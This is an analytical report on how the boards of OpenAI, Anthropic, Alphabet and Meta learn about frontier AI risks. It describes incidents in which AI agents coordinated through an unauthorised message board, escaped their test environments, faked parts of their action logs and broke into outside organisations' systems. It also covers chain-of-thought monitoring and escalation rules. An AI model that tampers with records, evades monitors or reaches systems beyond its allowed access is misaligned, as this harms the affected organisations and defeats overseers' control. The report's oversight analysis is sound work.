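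Two OpenAI employees apparently emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra precautions followed.

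The reporters had seen messages, but the employees are anonymous, and executives at a large company receive many warnings that come to nothing. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote that the directors should be liable if they now fail to act against management. Holding them liable would still require proof of bad faith, and it is unclear from the passage he quoted whether the executives ever passed the warning on.

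The employees seem to have been right about the gap. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of cheating or sabotage. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had mostly used them on the coding agents its own staff worked with.

A director who asked every quarter what share of agent activity the monitors covered would have learned this without a whistleblower, as long as management included research tests in the total.

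### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate while its own inquiry was still going on. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

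But OpenAI chose the period METR could study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting. The terms also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its planned repairs. METR did not set out to establish who at OpenAI knew what, so information about that comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted. The investigators stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that they had made some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators. An investigator working for the SSC would have less reason to worry about future invitations, and the committee could ask for an account of the staff's decisions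 as well as the agents' behaviour.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully faked part of the record of its actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may concern different records. Either way, METR's finding affects every figure a board might receive about agents, so directors should ask someone independent to test whether agents can alter the logs behind those figures.

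### Three escalation rules applied to these dates

OpenAI could have required staff to alert the SSC on the same day about any unexplained communication between agents, any loss of containment (an agent reaching something outside its test environment), and any restart after a safety-related stop.

The first two rules work only once somebody notices the problem, so the calculation starts when the team noticed it, which OpenAI dates to around 26 May. It ends on 20 July, the earliest day the directors could have learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

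| Rule | First event that staff knew about | Days before the attack began | Days before 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained communication between agents | A team sees agents using the message board, about 26 May | 46 | 55 |
| Loss of containment | The same team sees agents on the internet, about 26 May | 46 | 55 |
| Restart after a safety-related stop | Evaluations resume, 7 July | 4 | 13 |

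If the SSC first heard on 24 July, each rule would have brought the news forward by four more days. If the team in May had failed to report, the 27 June alert would still have triggered the communication rule 14 days before the attack. Responders confirmed on 5 July that agents controlled the server, so the containment rule would have applied at least six days before the attack.

These gains depend on how the rules are worded. On 27 June the responders explained the messages as agents trying to solve a hacking test, so under a rule about "unexplained" communication they could reasonably have reported nothing. "Unauthorised" would be a better word, because staff can check the communication against what they had allowed. A manager could also have called the July crash a maintenance problem, so the third rule should cover any restart after agents have broken through a control, whatever the official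 reason for the stop.

An alert would not have guaranteed that the directors acted. In May it would have described agents leaving notes about missing files, and a busy director might not have seen why that mattered. But the agents behind most of the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board was in use, so a good question from a director in May or June could have led the company to look at what its training was rewarding.

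The restart alert would have come much later, but it would have come with a decision. A director could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server and how anyone knew that they couldn't do it again. The managers would have had to talk to the responders from 27 June to answer those questions.

### How many false alarms the rules would cause

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate how often these rules would send directors false alarms, so any estimate must use invented numbers. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a month, its monitors wrongly flag one in 10,000, and on-call staff clear nine out of ten of those flags the same day. The monitors would raise 100 false flags a month, and ten would reach the SSC. The number reaching the SSC would rise to 100 if the monitors made ten times as many mistakes and fall to one if they made a tenth as many.

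Ten short notices a month would be tolerable if they went to the committee's chair or, better, to the committee's own staff. With a hundred a month, everyone would soon learn to ignore them. A threshold of a million tasks may also be too low for a large developer, since METR reported that OpenAI's July experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents.

The restart rule would cause far fewer false alarms, because someone decides to restart and no monitor has to detect it. OpenAI has disclosed about three restarts in July and August: the evaluations on 7 July, smaller training work after a two-week pause, and a large training run on 28 August. The rule would have sent directors one or two alerts a month in an exceptionally bad summer, and they would probably have wanted all of them.

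The difficulty with the other two rules is that on-call staff keep the numbers down by clearing alerts, and on 27 June they cleared an important one. The SSC could ask for a monthly count of cleared alerts and have an independent reviewer reread a small random sample.

OpenAI could replace most of these guesses with data it already has. Since the attack, it has searched millions of past agent runs for misbehaviour. It could apply the rules to a year of records and work out how many alerts each rule would have sent, what share concerned real failures, how many hours staff would have spent on false alarms, and how many failures the rules would have missed. Anthropic and Meta, whose models also got into other organisations' systems, could do the same.

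In the count, 1,200 agents on one message board should be a single event, and alerts should be graded by severity. In one training run described in OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while serious cases rose sharply, which a director who saw only the total would have missed.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

A company can also be slow to inform the people its agents have affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

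At least a month therefore passed before OpenAI knew of the event, and another 10 to 40 days before the government did. The notification came at least 72 days after the event.

Part of the second delay may have been unavoidable, because engineers have to establish what an agent touched before they can report much about it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the affected organisations, so the company may have had many cases to work through. But OpenAI could have sent a short first notice and followed it with the details.

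A containment rule would have required OpenAI to tell the SSC in August, on the day the company found out. The directors could then have asked why the government hadn't been told. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The rule would work better if it also set a deadline for telling outsiders.

### What OpenAI changed in monitoring and escalation

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of frontier models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

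OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This may be the most valuable change, because it reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the start of the shutdown.

The company is also writing a list of events that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries. It plans to specify who can pause work and who must approve resuming it. Together, these measures are nearly the same as the three rules above.

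But every step OpenAI has described ends with its own staff and managers. Its technical report mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) only as the body that provides independent oversight, and gives no deadline for telling directors anything. An engineer should hear about a serious alert within half an hour, but the SSC might not hear until the next day or its next meeting.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new one. Even if the estimate is right, OpenAI could have gained much more time, 46 days, by passing on what one team had already seen.

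At least one failure came later. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and resigned, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop an agent. He argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear. The changes after July fit that description, though by repairing its monitoring after the attack the company is at least learning from it.

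OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* warned that this monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. Customers will presumably complain when it does, which should give OpenAI better evidence about false alarms than it gets from its own staff.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, in mid-August and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* sets out a case for this change. People may send warnings to a central team and consider the matter closed, whereas analysts who sit with the engineers can get things fixed. That is plausible, but the warnings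 of May and June were lost between groups, and spreading the analysts out creates more points where this can happen. Someone also still has to combine their findings for the SSC.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The employees called this a pretext and said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking.

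The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the SSC could look at the personnel records and talk to the remaining safety staff without their managers present. It has a practical reason to do so, since the two employees who emailed executives before the attack were describing a gap in monitoring that none of the three escalation rules would have caught, because no agent had yet done anything.

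## Anthropic: risk reports to a board partly chosen by a trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and they set up their own company's oversight differently. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what management must send to the directors and the trustees. The policy is public, but some of the documents behind the powers of OpenAI's SSC remain private.

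### The trust and the directors it elects

The trust has five seats. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in late 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a Fortune report, described Stubbs as filling one of two vacancies, so one seat was apparently still empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, but he is not on the late 2026 list and has presumably left.

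The trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. This gives management some influence over who will oversee it.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust started in 2023 with one of five seats. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined the board. The co-founders' special share dominates the vote for the other three seats. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of the seven co-founders can control it.

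Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also chairs the board, and a chair normally has a large say over the agenda. The lead independent director, Reed Hastings of Netflix, could offset this by meeting the other outside directors without her and adding his own agenda items. Anthropic said the trust appointed him.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on it. Paul Christiano, who is, was a trustee in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, but he now sits on OpenAI's SSC. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs may help a little, because he has written about AI models giving different answers to the same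 question, which makes safety tests harder to interpret.

The board's safety and risk committee has a similar gap. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to judging evidence a company has produced about its own product, and that experience should transfer fairly well. But neither he nor Chris Liddell, the other member, comes from AI research, and they may not notice if the testers left out an obvious experiment.

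### How much power the trust has

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap so in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 filing. Trustees who lost confidence in Dario Amodei would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. This would take longer than OpenAI's directors took to dismiss Sam Altman, but the delay might force the trustees to collect better evidence.

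During the OpenAI crisis, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said no, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. She is probably right, because four directors out of seven can outvote the rest. Israel's answer would also reassure investors more than the public, because a board that could never remove its chief executive would be of little use if he hid a danger from it.

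Critics have worried more about whether stockholders could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it. It argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

Anthropic's stock-market filing partly answers this by describing the rights of each share class. Outside investors can't win an ordinary shareholder vote against the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. But Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on a narrow set of matters. If his reading is correct, the trust can be overruled largely by the people whose work it is supposed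 to oversee.

That arrangement may not last. If the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then no longer face a founders' vote, about 18 months after the number of founders fell below three.

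The trust has used its power to appoint directors. But Daniela Amodei said she was grateful that Narasimhan was joining, and an appointment that management welcomes doesn't show whether the trustees could appoint someone the founders opposed.

### Who writes a Risk Report and who reads it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

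Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

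So the directors normally hear about the decision after management has made it. They can still object, but they would be asking the chief executive to reverse himself, perhaps after customers have started using the model.

There is an exception when Anthropic relies on a marginal risk analysis, which is an argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risks. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. If it plays a smaller role, Anthropic has to explain the comparison with its competitors but doesn't need approval. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major. A director could test whether it is by asking management if it would make the same decision if Anthropic had no competitors.

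The internal comments are useful to the directors because they show what the company's own experts disliked about the report, even if the chief executive was unconvinced. The policy doesn't expressly require management to pass on the outsiders' comments, so the directors should ask for them.

Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. In the earlier example of the faulty monitoring tool, the engineer who found the gap never saw the green square that the directors saw. At Anthropic she could probably read nearly the same document as the board and object if it was wrong. This may be the best protection in the policy, because it takes almost no extra work and doesn't rely on the directors knowing what to ask. But the report has to be detailed enough for her to recognise her own work in it.

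The board and the trust also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving security, safeguards, alignment and policy work. The policy doesn't specify who writes or approves the roadmap. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them.

Some of these goals are easy to check but don't mean much. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A director can confirm that a project exists, but starting a security project doesn't make a model's weights harder to steal.

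A more useful goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. Management could report what share of that work the logs cover, and the board could track that figure each quarter. Another goal is for Anthropic's own testers to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays for finding them. The board could compare what the two groups find, as long as it also knew how many outsiders took part.

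### What a director could check

The policy specifies in some detail what a Risk Report must contain. The table sorts these contents by how much a director would have to rely on management's judgement.

| What the report must contain | Could a director check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability and alignment tests | Mostly | An independent tester could repeat a sample; whether the original testers tried hard enough is harder to judge |
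| The safeguards in place on a given date | Yes, that they were running | Internal audit could inspect the systems; how well they work needs further tests |
| Missed Roadmap goals | Yes | The directors already have the Roadmap |
| Noteworthy departures from earlier safeguards | Partly | Earlier reports describe the safeguards, but management decides what is noteworthy |
| The risk left after safeguards, for each threat | Very little | Experts have to estimate it |
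| How competitors' models and safeguards compare | Very little | Directors know even less about unreleased models elsewhere than managers do |
| Whether the benefits justify the risks | No | This is a judgement about values as well as facts |

The decision depends most on the items that are hardest to check. That isn't a fault in itself, since boards exist partly to make difficult judgements. But under the normal procedure the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision, so the directors need a way to test the facts behind it.

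Suppose a report claimed that Anthropic's filters stopped 98% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An auditor could repeat 200 of those attempts and expect about four to get through. If 20 did, then almost certainly either the claim was wrong or something had changed since the test. The auditor couldn't test a claim that the model doesn't "significantly help" a beginner this way, because two honest experts could watch the same person use the model and disagree about whether the help was significant.

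A report that covers only "noteworthy" events will also leave out those that staff think are minor at the time. When OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, for example, they decided that the test could continue.

Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called this "a very high bar", and a company could do a great deal of harm with models that don't meet it.

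The directors may also wait more than a month for an independent opinion on a decision management has already made, because the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews before the board sees the report, but hasn't yet committed to doing so.

### What changed in February 2026

Before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote capability reports on whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and safeguards reports on whether its protections were strong enough. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the October 2024 version, describes increasingly strict safety levels. Existing models had to meet the second level, and models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or do research on their own had to meet the third.

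A director could therefore ask whether the model had reached the threshold and whether it had the required protections. The thresholds were loosely worded, but Anthropic had set the standard in advance and committed to meeting it whatever its competitors did.

The company gave up that commitment in version 3.0. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may become less safe. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but its board still lost a fixed standard it could hold management to.

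In return, the directors get more information, and they get it on a regular schedule. Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose new risks, changes to safeguards since the last report, and goals the company failed to meet. Management also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, so directors can question its reasoning. The board probably knows more than it did before, but has less ground for insisting on a delay.

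Anthropic still has one firm commitment to delay. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting once it believes it no longer has a significant lead. The directors would depend heavily on managers to tell them how close competitors were, and the managers would have a financial reason to think them close. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing, at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within a year.

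Risk Reports also don't accompany each new model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The rule about notifying the board and the trust covers Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't expressly extend it to these analyses.

### How staff report breaches of the policy

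Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company has to investigate, record its findings and protect the employee who made the report from retaliation.

Every quarter, management must update the board on these reports, including the ones it considers unfounded. This is a strong rule because a manager at Anthropic who rejected a warning about a possible breach of the policy would still have to tell the board about it. At OpenAI, by contrast, executives reportedly rejected two employees' warnings about monitoring, and it is unclear whether any director heard of them.

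That condition matters because the rule might not cover concerns about something outside the policy. Anthropic's Risk Reports narrow this gap, because once a report has described a safeguard, the company must either keep it in place or record noteworthy changes to it. If a report claimed that monitors covered all internal tests, an employee who knew they didn't could report a possible breach. She would have a weaker basis for doing so if no report had mentioned the monitors.

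When Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. The policy doesn't specify a number of days, and an investigation could take weeks to confirm a breach. The directors should ask to read the original complaints, because they would learn very little from a quarterly paper stating that management received six reports and upheld one.

If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one person who receives it must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who believed Amodei had broken the policy might have to tell someone who works for him. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati were in a similar position at OpenAI.

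About once a year, Anthropic also has to commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review can establish whether the board received its quarterly updates, but it won't cover whether the company's safety decisions were sensible.

### The four break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Those dates don't show when the directors or trustees learned of the break-ins, and the policy sets no deadline from which an outsider could infer this.

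The policy has no rule that directors must hear about an incident as such. A break-in might have reached them through several of the routes already described, but each has a gap:

- A Risk Report can be slow. It has to be complete only up to a date as much as 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. An event on the day after that date might not have to appear for almost seven months.
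- A staff complaint reaches the board within about three months, but only if someone sees the event as a possible breach of the policy. An agent could break into a company's network without any employee having broken a rule.
- Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risks. The policy doesn't define "regularly" or require an extra briefing after an incident.

If Anthropic relied on the policy alone, its directors could have learned about the break-ins from the news. Management may well have called them the same day, and the board may have private rules about incidents. The same-day containment rule suggested for OpenAI would close this gap. Anthropic already has a suitable committee to receive the alerts, although the policy's governance rules don't mention it.

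Anthropic's directors would also find it hard to argue that such events were a side issue, because a Delaware court considering whether they were a central risk could quote the company's own filing. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its models might take harmful actions on their own. It added that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

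### What the trustees depend on management to tell them

The trustees have less direct access to the facts than the directors do. They need to know whether the company is safe and whether the directors they chose are asking about safety, but most of what they hear comes from the people those directors oversee.

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, partly fixed this. It made the briefings to the trust compulsory and let the trustees request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. The trustees must also approve the reviewers, whereas the board only has to be consulted. Here the trust has a stronger right to independent evidence than the directors do. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic has also agreed to embed outside evaluators, who may give both bodies another source of evidence.

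The quarterly updates on staff complaints go only to the board. The directors should also send them to the trustees, who would learn a good deal about how the directors respond to bad news.

The right to request a review is also less useful if the trustees wait until something looks wrong, because a reassuring report won't give them a reason to use it. They could request a review of one part of every Risk Report, and choose the part themselves after management has finished writing the report.

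## Alphabet and Meta: frontier AI inside founder-controlled listed companies

Alphabet and Meta have no equivalent to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's SSC. Their directors oversee frontier AI alongside search, advertising and social media, through committees that mostly deal with accounts, privacy and legal compliance. Each board met eight times in 2025.

Founders hold most of the votes at both companies, but this affects the two boards differently. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, is not a founder, so the directors could dismiss him as long as the founders didn't object. If the founders disagreed with each other, the other shareholders would decide. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. If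 the directors dismissed him, he could vote them out at the next annual meeting.

### The committees that cover AI

Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, as the company had agreed to do when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust. The committee's three members also make up the Audit Committee. Its charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, requires at least four meetings a year and does not mention AI, though the company told shareholders that the committee covers AI risks "as needed".

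Management has to report to the committee "as necessary or appropriate". The charter doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the directors can't safely assume that nothing is wrong when management reports nothing, any more than Boeing's directors could.

The committee can examine any of Alphabet's records, question any employee and hire advisers at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk can also contact its members directly at any time.

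Alphabet's board chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist. Another director, Frances Arnold, is a professor of bioengineering who could probably follow a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Neither sits on the Risk and Compliance Committee, but Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* let directors attend any committee's meetings.

At Meta, the Audit & Privacy Committee, which the board created in June 2025, oversees AI. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) treats privacy very differently from generative AI, which it lists under "product compliance" beside cybersecurity and the wellbeing of young users.

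| | Privacy | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from management | Every quarter, including newly discovered material risks | No AI report specified; a yearly review of the company's programme for complying with the law |
| Outside check | An independent assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present | None specified |
| Responsible employee | A compliance officer whom only the committee can remove | None specified |
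| After a bad assessment | Management must present a repair plan at the same meeting or the next | Nothing specified |

Meta's privacy column is based on a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Meta therefore already knows how to give directors regular and partly independent information about a technical risk. The White House accord that Google and Meta signed in September 2026 may push them to do something similar for AI, since it calls for an outside auditor and a board committee.

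The committee's remit over AI may also have become narrower. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave an earlier committee responsibility for "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". The current charter omits the word "development", and a manager could argue that a model still in testing isn't a product.

Meta also has a Risk & Strategy Committee, which advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The committee was created in June 2025, and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) records two meetings that year. Its listed duties cover technology and new lines of business but don't mention safety.

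### Where the safety frameworks stop

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, if a test showed that a new Gemini model was close to a dangerous level of hacking skill, the company would draw up a response plan and an internal governance body would approve it. The framework gave Google's Trust & Compliance Council and two councils inside Google DeepMind as examples of such a body. It didn't require anyone to tell Alphabet's directors.

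A finding could still reach the directors through Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, who co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council and meets the Risk and Compliance Committee in private sessions "as appropriate". It would go from the testers to the council, then to Walker, then to three directors, and at each step someone would have to decide that it was important enough to pass on.

Alphabet also told shareholders that AI risks come under internal committees "that include members of Google's senior management and our Board". This doesn't show that outside directors take part, because Pichai is both a senior manager and a director, and his presence alone would make the statement true.

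Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, sorted models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta would stop developing a model with "critical" risk and would not release one with "high" risk unless it could reduce the danger. Specialists assessed the model and company leaders decided, so this process also ended with executives. A director at Meta could reasonably ask for one line on each new model with its rating, the date and the approver's name.

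Alphabet could provide a similar figure with fairly little work. It told shareholders that it keeps a "comprehensive, and auditable system of record" of all its AI models and applications. An internal auditor could compare that list with the councils' decisions and tell the board how many models had gone ahead without a review.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders of both companies voted on AI proposals in 2026. The Meta percentages come from the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

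| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Votes the founders control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Formal oversight by the Audit Committee of AI and its risks to human rights | 3.7% | 52.7% |
| Alphabet | An outside assessment of what more the company could do about AI-generated falsehoods | 9.3% | 52.7% |
| Alphabet | A yearly report on the risks of using other people's data improperly in AI | 12.2% | 52.7% |
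| Meta | A report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI | 10% | Most of the 66% carried by Class B shares |
| Meta | A data protection assessment of its AI chatbots | 6.6% | Most of the 66% carried by Class B shares |

The first proposal is the most relevant to what information a board receives. A Canadian church pension fund led it, and complained that Alphabet had removed human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025. Alphabet replied that the whole board already oversees AI, that its directors have unusual technical expertise, and that broad charters let committees stay "nimble". Broad charters are flexible, but they also make it hard for a director to show that management failed to report something.

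Alphabet answered the other two proposals by pointing to its existing safeguards, including more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which its staff tried to make its models misbehave. In response to the data proposal, Meta said that it already reviews these risks and that its Audit & Privacy Committee oversees them. Meta's board had also opposed proposals on AI data and deepfakes, apparently in its 2025 filing, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*.

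The founders' votes guaranteed these defeats, but they don't fully explain them. If Page and Brin voted against the church fund's proposal and every other shareholder voted, about 8% of the other votes supported it. The share would be somewhat higher if turnout was lower. On the same assumptions, about two-thirds of the other votes supported a proposal to give every Alphabet share equal voting power. Many outside shareholders were evidently willing to oppose management, but few did so to have a board committee oversee AI. Some may have thought the Audit Committee was the wrong one for the job, since Alphabet had just created another committee for risk.

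Meta's investors showed more interest. If all the Class B votes went against the data report, about a third of the other votes supported it.

None of the five proposals mentioned weapons or AI agents that escape a test. The church fund's proposal was broad enough to include them because it covered how Alphabet carries out its AI development policies. Under the other four, shareholders would have learned about data and false information, but directors would have learned little about catastrophic risks.

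### Two break-ins and the test of materiality

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into three companies while the security firm Irregular was testing its hacking skills. The model was supposed to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, the model got onto the internet through a fault in the test setup and guessed a password to enter the real company's service. In two other runs, it used login details from public repositories to get into two more companies.

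Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google had notified the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had also told the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But Google hadn't thought a public announcement was necessary, because Gemini had stopped by itself and done no harm.

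Meta had disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, also in connection with Irregular's tests. It said that the model had not escaped from a secure testing space or carried out an advanced attack. That may be true, since a model can reach outside systems without escaping if its testing space is mistakenly left connected to the internet.

Neither company appears to have said whether its directors knew before the public did. A company may tell its board things it chooses not to publish. But listed companies sort much of their information by whether it is material, and this affects what goes into board papers as well as what investors see.

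Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Accountants often start by comparing the amount involved with profit, though they are supposed to consider other factors too. Meta made an operating profit of $83.28 billion in 2025, so if its model's break-in had cost the company $10 million, the loss would have equaled a little over an hour of that profit.

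Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But that rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, and Gemini endangered those of other people.

So the financial test would almost certainly not have raised either incident when it happened. By late July, a lawyer could have made a stronger case for raising the Google incident, because a reasonable investor might have worried that Google's models could do what OpenAI's had just done to Hugging Face. But someone at Google would have had to look again at an event that had seemed minor in May.

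Alphabet's rules for its board are wider than the securities test, but they filter risks in a similar way. Alphabet told shareholders that the full board covers cybersecurity, along with other matters that could pose a "material risk" to the company, including to its finances, operations or reputation. A break-in could count as a risk to reputation, but before the press report a manager could have expected it to stay private and so do little damage. The list covers danger to outsiders only if it also threatens Alphabet.

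Google's explanation is also weak because it relies on the absence of harm, which is a lagging indicator. The Texas City refinery also went years without an explosion while its workers overfilled the tower. Gemini stopped itself, which is a good sign about the model, but the test environment had still failed to contain it three times.

Under the same-day containment rule proposed for OpenAI, Alphabet's directors would have learned of the incident by the end of July, at least seven weeks before the public did. No one would have had to judge its financial importance first.

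### The case for the listed-company model

Alphabet and Meta also have some advantages over younger developers. Alphabet's Audit Committee met thirteen times in 2025 and has the outside auditors report directly to the directors. Both companies have internal audit teams and confidential ways for staff to complain about accounting. OpenAI's nonprofit had to build almost everything from scratch.

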